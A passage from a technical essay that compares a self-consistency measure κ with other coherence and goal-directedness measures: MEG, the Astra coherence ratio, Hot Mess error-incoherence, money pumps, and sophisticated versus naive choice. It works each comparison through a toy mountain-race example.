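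*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* offers some evidence that inferred rewards can predict behaviour in new conditions. In a simulated recommender system, it inferred users' preferences and then made their favourite topics rarer. Policies based on the inferred rewards kept performing well, while policies that copied the users' earlier choices got worse. But the simulated users were designed to be optimal for reward plus entropy, so the experiment doesn't show what the method would infer from an incoherent agent.

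The other remedy is to limit which goals count as plausible. Suppose the evaluator is confident that the runner cares only about whether it finishes, not how quickly or by which trail. The goal-conditioned runner always finishes, so both trails have the same value, and every order-respecting rule splits the first turn evenly. The runner's κ is therefore at least 0.020 nats for every reward of this kind. This is less than 0.059, but the evaluator doesn't need to know exactly what a finish is worth.

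A language model trained with a KL penalty can be optimal for its training objective and still have a positive κ on the task reward alone. The evaluator should therefore also calculate the divergence with the penalty included in the values. If the divergence is then zero, the training objective accounts for the behaviour, and more training on the same objective would not change it.

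## How does it differ from other measures of coherence and goal-directedness?

Other measures called coherence or goal-directedness need different inputs than κ does, and they can rank the same agents differently, even in the mountain race.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we can attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Computing MEG requires a utility function (which plays the role of the reward), a policy or a record of its behaviour, and the ability to run other policies in the same environment.

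The predictions come from soft-optimal policies, the best policies for expected utility plus entropy. A parameter β, an inverse temperature, sets how strongly such a policy pursues the utility. At β = 0 it acts at random, and at negative β it favours bad outcomes. Write π_β for the soft-optimal policy and u for the uniform one. MEG is the margin by which the best-fitting soft-optimal policy beats random guessing at predicting the agent's actions:

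MEG(π) = max over β of E[Σ_t log(π_β(a_t|s_t) / u(a_t|s_t))], averaging over trajectories drawn from π

For a fixed β, multiplying and dividing by π(a_t|s_t) inside the logarithm splits the average into two trajectory divergences:

E[Σ_t log(π_β/u)] = E[Σ_t log(π/u)] − E[Σ_t log(π/π_β)] = KL(π ‖ u) − KL(π ‖ π_β)

The first divergence doesn't depend on β, so the best fit is the soft-optimal policy with the smallest divergence from the agent. A high score requires behaviour far from random and close to some soft-optimal policy.

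κ is also a divergence from the agent to a soft policy. But it takes that policy from the agent's own later choices, fixes the temperature in advance, and gives no credit for being far from random. In the race, with the log of the success chance as the utility, the two measures compare as follows:

| Runner | MEG | κ at δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coin-tossing | 0 | infinite |
| Always forest, would turn wrongly on the ridge | 0.288 | 0 |
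| Goal-conditioned | 0.297 | 0.059 |
| Takes the ridge with probability 4/7 | 0.406 | 0 |
| Always ridge, turns correctly | 1.386 | 0.560 |
| Always ridge, turns wrongly | 1.386 | infinite |

(The last two runners never enter the forest, and the others toss a coin there. For MEG, a fall counts as an arbitrarily large loss.)

The goal-conditioned runner is exactly soft-optimal at β = 1, as the entropy-bonus calculation showed, so its second divergence is zero and its MEG is as high as its distance from random allows. MEG therefore can't detect the mistake about the second turn. The measures also disagree about the last runner, which falls in every race but gets the maximum MEG because the policy that fits it best is fully optimized for losing. MacDermott and colleagues point out this property and suggest making the score negative for agents that do worse than random.

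MEG and κ also differ when transitions are random, because MEG uses expected utility and κ uses the chance of success. In the earlier choice between a sure −1 and a gamble on 0 or −3, the agent conditioned on success has a κ of zero but a MEG of only 0.016. The best-fitting β is negative because the agent gambles more often than not, which looks like a slight preference for lower expected utility.

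MEG also doesn't depend on the units of the utility, whereas κ does. MacDermott and colleagues consider a mouse that moves towards a piece of cheese with probability 0.8, where getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. Its MEG is 0.19, and doubling the utilities leaves this unchanged because the best β halves. If we subtract the maximum utility to get rewards of 0 and −2, the mouse's κ at δ = 1 is 0.027 nats. Doubling these rewards raises κ to 0.318 nats.

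MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent must reach a goal square beside a cliff while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. As they made the agent's moves more random, its MEG fell towards zero. They then kept the agent optimal but widened the goal from one square to as many as four. MEG for the true reward fell again, because more policies now did well, which made success weaker evidence of a goal. When they instead used a neural network to find the best-fitting utility over positions, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, as if only those were its goal.

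κ needn't fall when a task gets easier. If every path in the race succeeded, the utility would be constant and every runner's MEG would be zero. A runner who always took the same route would have a κ of 2 ln 2, or 1.39 nats, for ignoring ties.

Searching over utilities brings back the problem that almost any policy fits some reward. MacDermott and colleagues limit this problem by defining the utility over a chosen set of variables that excludes the agent's own actions. The choice of variables matters a great deal, and they warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would reveal little.

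A later measure comes closer to the idea behind κ. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance on a task with what it could achieve by fully using its own capabilities. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means random performance. An agent that measures blocks badly can still score 1 at building a tower if it does the best it can with those measurements. The method needs separate estimates of the relevant capabilities, and a score above 1 is a sign that those estimates are wrong.

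The goal-conditioned runner can turn correctly on the ridge, so it would win every race if it fully used its abilities. If the scale is linear, it scores (0.85 − 0.625)/(1 − 0.625) = 0.6. The runner that avoids the ridge because it would turn wrongly there scores 1 if we count the wrong turn as an inability, and its κ is zero too. But the coherent runner that takes the ridge four times in seven scores 0.71, because this measure counts a soft response to values as a failure to use one's abilities.

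*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that the 2025 measure is distinct from performance and generalises across tasks. It expresses more doubt about inferring goals from behaviour. In principle, an observer can identify an agent's goal through experiments if the agent is optimal and sees everything relevant, and if the observer can design the agent's environments. Language model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions.

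### Counting the goals a policy could serve

If every policy is optimal for some reward, one can still count how many rewards it is optimal for. This was the approach of a 2024 project in the Astra Fellowship, a research programme, under the mentorship of the AI researcher Richard Ngo. The project's first post, *Measuring coherence of policies in toy environments*, compares two ways of generating a policy. One picks an action at random in every state. The other draws random rewards for all the transitions and then picks a policy that is optimal for them. Coherence is the ratio

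C(π) = P(π | random reward, then optimal policy) / P(π | random policy)

The calculation needs the environment and a distribution over rewards, but no particular reward. Since few random rewards make any given policy optimal, the project estimated the ratio indirectly. It generated a set of policies, half each way, and trained a classifier to tell the two halves apart. If the classifier assigns probability p that a policy came from a reward, Bayes' rule gives C = p/(1 − p).

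Suppose, for example, that an agent can be in either of two places, and at each step it stays or moves to the other. The four transitions have independent random rewards, and the discount factor is close to 1. A policy of always staying put has a coherence ratio close to zero. It is almost never optimal, because staying in one place nearly always gives more reward than staying in the other, and the agent should go to the better place. Always moving has a ratio of 7/6, and staying in one place while always leaving the other has a ratio of 17/12.

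The race, by contrast, is a symmetric tree. Relabeling its paths turns any deterministic policy into any other, so all eight are optimal for the same share of random rewards. Each therefore has a coherence of exactly 1 on the Astra measure, including the policy of the runner who always falls. At δ = 1, κ for these eight policies ranges from 0.56 nats to infinity. The Astra measure depends on the shape of the environment and cannot detect a mistake about a known goal.

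In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) tested the idea on 10,000 random environments, each with ten states and four actions. They also used sparse rewards, which are zero or nearly zero on most transitions, on the grounds that a simple goal should need few rewards to specify. The best clue that a policy came from a reward was the number of states in which it stayed forever, followed by the number of options available in the states it reached. A neural network using these clues did no better than logistic regression.

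They then fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, counting the training error on every token in one version and on a single random token per sequence in another. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations could still tell the two versions apart after fine-tuning on a different set of problems, and it placed a version trained on ten tokens between them, so the sparsity of the training signal leaves a detectable trace. It is unclear whether this trace has anything to do with pursuing a goal, because a model trained on one token per sequence isn't obviously more purposeful than one trained on all of them.

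### How much repeated attempts vary

In 2026 the word "incoherence" became better known in another sense. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, wanted to know whether capable models will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They had a model attempt the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

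Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the spread of its answers around their average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its answers are right on average. The method requires a correct answer and repeated attempts at each question (at least 30 in this study), but it doesn't require an estimate of what the model expects to happen next.

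In coding tasks scored by pass-or-fail tests, a test that the model passes with probability p adds 1 − p to the error and p(1 − p) to the variance. With a single test, the error-incoherence (variance divided by error) is therefore p, the model's success rate. With several tests, it is the chance that a test the model failed on one attempt would pass on another.

If we treat each race as one pass-or-fail test, the goal-conditioned runner has an error-incoherence of 0.85. The coherent runner at δ = 1 has an error-incoherence of 0.893, although its κ is zero. The runner that falls every time has an error-incoherence of 0, the most coherent score possible, but its κ is infinite. The best runner makes no errors, so its error-incoherence is undefined.

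Hägele and colleagues measured Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The clearest finding was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. This wasn't only because harder questions take longer, since the pattern also held across attempts at the same question. Coding attempts with more actions than usual scored about as well as shorter ones, but their error-incoherence was much higher. Error-incoherence can differ even when average scores are the same. A model that passes each of two tests half the time has an error-incoherence of 0.5, while a model that always passes one and always fails the other has an error-incoherence of 0.

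Results on model size were mixed. As the Qwen3 models grew, up to 32 billion parameters, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Another test used small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, that learned to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards a minimum. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. Averaging several answers to the same question divided the variance by the number of answers. If bias and variance start out equal, averaging 32 answers lowers the error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.03.

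The post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argued that the paper conflated this technical meaning of "incoherent" with the ordinary one. Under the technical meaning, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost totally incoherent, although it hardly ever makes mistakes, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as coherent. The critic also read most of the experiments as showing that coherence stayed the same or improved as models got larger, but accepted that the result on task length was worth reporting.

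One of the paper's authors replied that the term had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The author conceded that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment, and named two other properties that the study had not measured: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single attempt fit together. The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence" for the measure.

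The critic is right about the word, and the race strengthens the point, since an agent can raise its error-incoherence just by winning more often. The ratio is still useful for deciding what to do about failures, because trying again or averaging answers will help if most of them come from variance but not if they come from bias. κ can't be used to tell whether those remedies will help, since an agent can misjudge itself in exactly the same way on every attempt.

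### Preferences that trades can exploit

An older meaning of coherence concerns preferences. Someone who has B, and who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, would pay a dollar to swap B for A, another to swap A for C, and a third to swap C for B. They end up with B again, three dollars poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump. Xu and Rivera note that researchers often justify modelling an agent with a utility function by citing theorems from von Neumann, Savage and others, which link axioms about preferences to maximising expected utility. Testing for this kind of coherence requires observing the agent's choices among many options, but doesn't require fixing a reward in advance.

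A policy can pass this test and still have a positive κ. For example, the runner who always takes the forest, but would turn correctly on the ridge, has a κ of 0.85 nats at δ = 1. A simple preference for finishing in the forest explains everything the runner does, and nobody can pump money out of an agent with that preference.

An agent with zero κ can also be exploited. Suppose it holds a ticket that always wins, and a trader has one that wins three times in four. The trader offers 100 times to swap whichever ticket the agent holds for the other, and each swap also multiplies the agent's chance of winning by 0.99. An agent that declines every offer is certain to win. An agent that is coherent in every state at temperature δ = 1 accepts about half the offers and wins only 54% of the time. Because it correctly predicts its later swaps, it sees little difference between the tickets until the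 last few rounds. Lowering δ to 0.1 raises its chance of winning only to 61%, because even then a 1% reduction barely affects its choices.

AI safety researchers have debated whether consistent preferences imply goal-directed behaviour. Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that they don't, because if utility can depend on the complete history of the world, any behaviour maximises some utility function, even a robot's constant twitching. Katja Grace replied in 2021 that an agent that notices its preferences working against each other still has a reason to change them, which should push agents towards pursuing consistent goals over time.

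The two positions are compatible, since Shah's is about what follows from consistency alone and Grace's is about what agents tend to become. Shah's point is the same problem as the fact that every policy is optimal for some reward, and κ avoids it only by assuming a reward. Retraining an agent on its own actions is a concrete example of the pressure Grace describes, because it removes a mistake that makes the agent less likely to succeed. But this pressure acts on the chance of success and developers have to apply it, so a frozen model is not under it, whatever its preferences.

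### Predicting one's own later choices

The idea closest to κ comes from economics and philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes how a series of choices can serve a person's concerns badly even though each choice seems to serve them well. In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz studied people whose preferences change over time and distinguished those who ignore the change from those who plan around it.

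In Peter Hammond's 1976 example, a potential addict would most like to try a drug and then stop, would next prefer never to try it, and least wants to become addicted. But after trying it, they will want to continue. A naive chooser tries the drug, expecting to stop, and becomes addicted. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and never starts. Edward McClennen defended a third response in 1990, resolute choice, in which the person plans to try the drug and stop, and then keeps to the plan.

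The runner who would turn wrongly on the ridge is in a similar position:

| Type of chooser | First turn | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Naive: expects to turn correctly, but doesn't | Ridge | Always falls |
| Sophisticated: expects the wrong turn | Forest | Succeeds three times in four |
| Resolute: plans to turn correctly and does | Ridge | Always succeeds |

The sophisticated runner in the table is the blundering runner with a κ of zero. The goal-conditioned runner fits none of the three types. It makes the opposite mistake from a naive chooser, trusting its later self too little, because it expects to choose at random at a turn it will get right.

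Collins's *Sophisticated present bias* describes people who give extra weight to whatever happens today. A naive and a sophisticated person can be equally impatient and equally biased towards the present but still choose differently, because only the sophisticated one correctly expects to have the same bias later. The naive person plans forwards from today, while a sophisticated plan has to start from the last choice and work backwards. Karwowski and Douglas construct a coherent policy in the same way.

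The most important similarity between a coherent policy and a sophisticated chooser is therefore that both make choices that fit an accurate forecast of their own later ones. But a sophisticated chooser also takes the best option given that forecast, and in the race a runner who does this and turns correctly still has a κ of 0.56 nats at δ = 1. The classic examples involve changing preferences, whereas κ applies one reward throughout, so a later change of taste counts as a mistake. κ also depends only on what an agent does, so the resolute runner in the table gets the same score as a sophisticated runner who never had a tendency to turn wrongly.

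Sophistication seems to be rare in people. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* reports an experiment that recorded both the subjects' decisions and how they valued the decision problems. Most subjects were either naive or resolute, with naive subjects slightly more common, and very few were sophisticated. A model trained on records of human choices therefore can't simply learn sophistication from them.

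### Uncertainty about the environment

The last related idea is a criticism of control as inference, the framework that gives rise to goal conditioning. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) argue that the framework lacks a coherent notion of optimality when the agent doesn't yet know its environment. Its "posterior" over actions is not the probability that each action is best, given what the agent has seen. Karwowski and Douglas mention the similarity in name but treat this as a separate problem from their own.

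O'Donoghue and colleagues show the fault in a task with one choice per episode. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent initially considers these equally likely. All the other actions give slightly less than 1. A sensible agent tries action 2 once, since the loss from one bad reward is small compared with the gain from many good ones. On average, its total reward is 1.5 lower than that of an agent that knew from the start which reward action 2 gives.

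Soft Q-learning, a standard algorithm from the inference framework, rates action 2 by its average reward of 0. With 100 actions and a temperature of 1, an agent that chooses by a softmax over these averages tries action 2 about once in 270 episodes. Adding more unhelpful actions keeps the agent ignorant for longer.

The agent has no later choices within an episode to misjudge. If an evaluator uses the average payments as rewards, the agent's κ at δ = 1 is zero, because its actions match the softmax exactly. However, the agent ignores the value of gaining information. The goal-conditioned runner, by contrast, knows everything about its race but has a positive κ.

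Their remedy, K-learning, averages the exponential of an action's value over what the agent believes possible, so it favours actions that might turn out very well. In this task at temperature 1, action 2 has a weight of (e² + e⁻²)/2, or 3.76, compared with 2.72 for action 1. The soft Q-values behind κ contain the same kind of average, but taken over random transitions. This produces the misplaced optimism about luck that Levine warned of, because a gamble that gives a low reward half the time will keep doing so. Optimism is more useful when the reward is unknown but fixed, since one try reveals it.

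A measure's purpose also affects the order of the divergence's two arguments. O'Donoghue and colleagues put the probability that each action is optimal first and the agent's policy second, so the penalty is infinite if the agent never tries an action that might be best. This suits an agent that still has to explore. κ uses the opposite order, which suits an agent whose values are already known.

To test longer plans, O'Donoghue and colleagues used DeepSea, a square grid in which the agent drops one row per step and reaches the only reward by moving right every time. Each move right carries a small penalty. K-learning performed well as the grid grew, as did Thompson sampling, which acts on a randomly drawn guess about the environment, but soft Q-learning did not. DeepSea resembles the card game with its run of diamonds in that a random player almost never completes the sequence. But in the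 card game, the conditioned model correctly estimates the recorded players' odds and uses them as its own, whereas an agent new to DeepSea has no evidence that the reward exists, so information about its own later moves would not help it find the reward.
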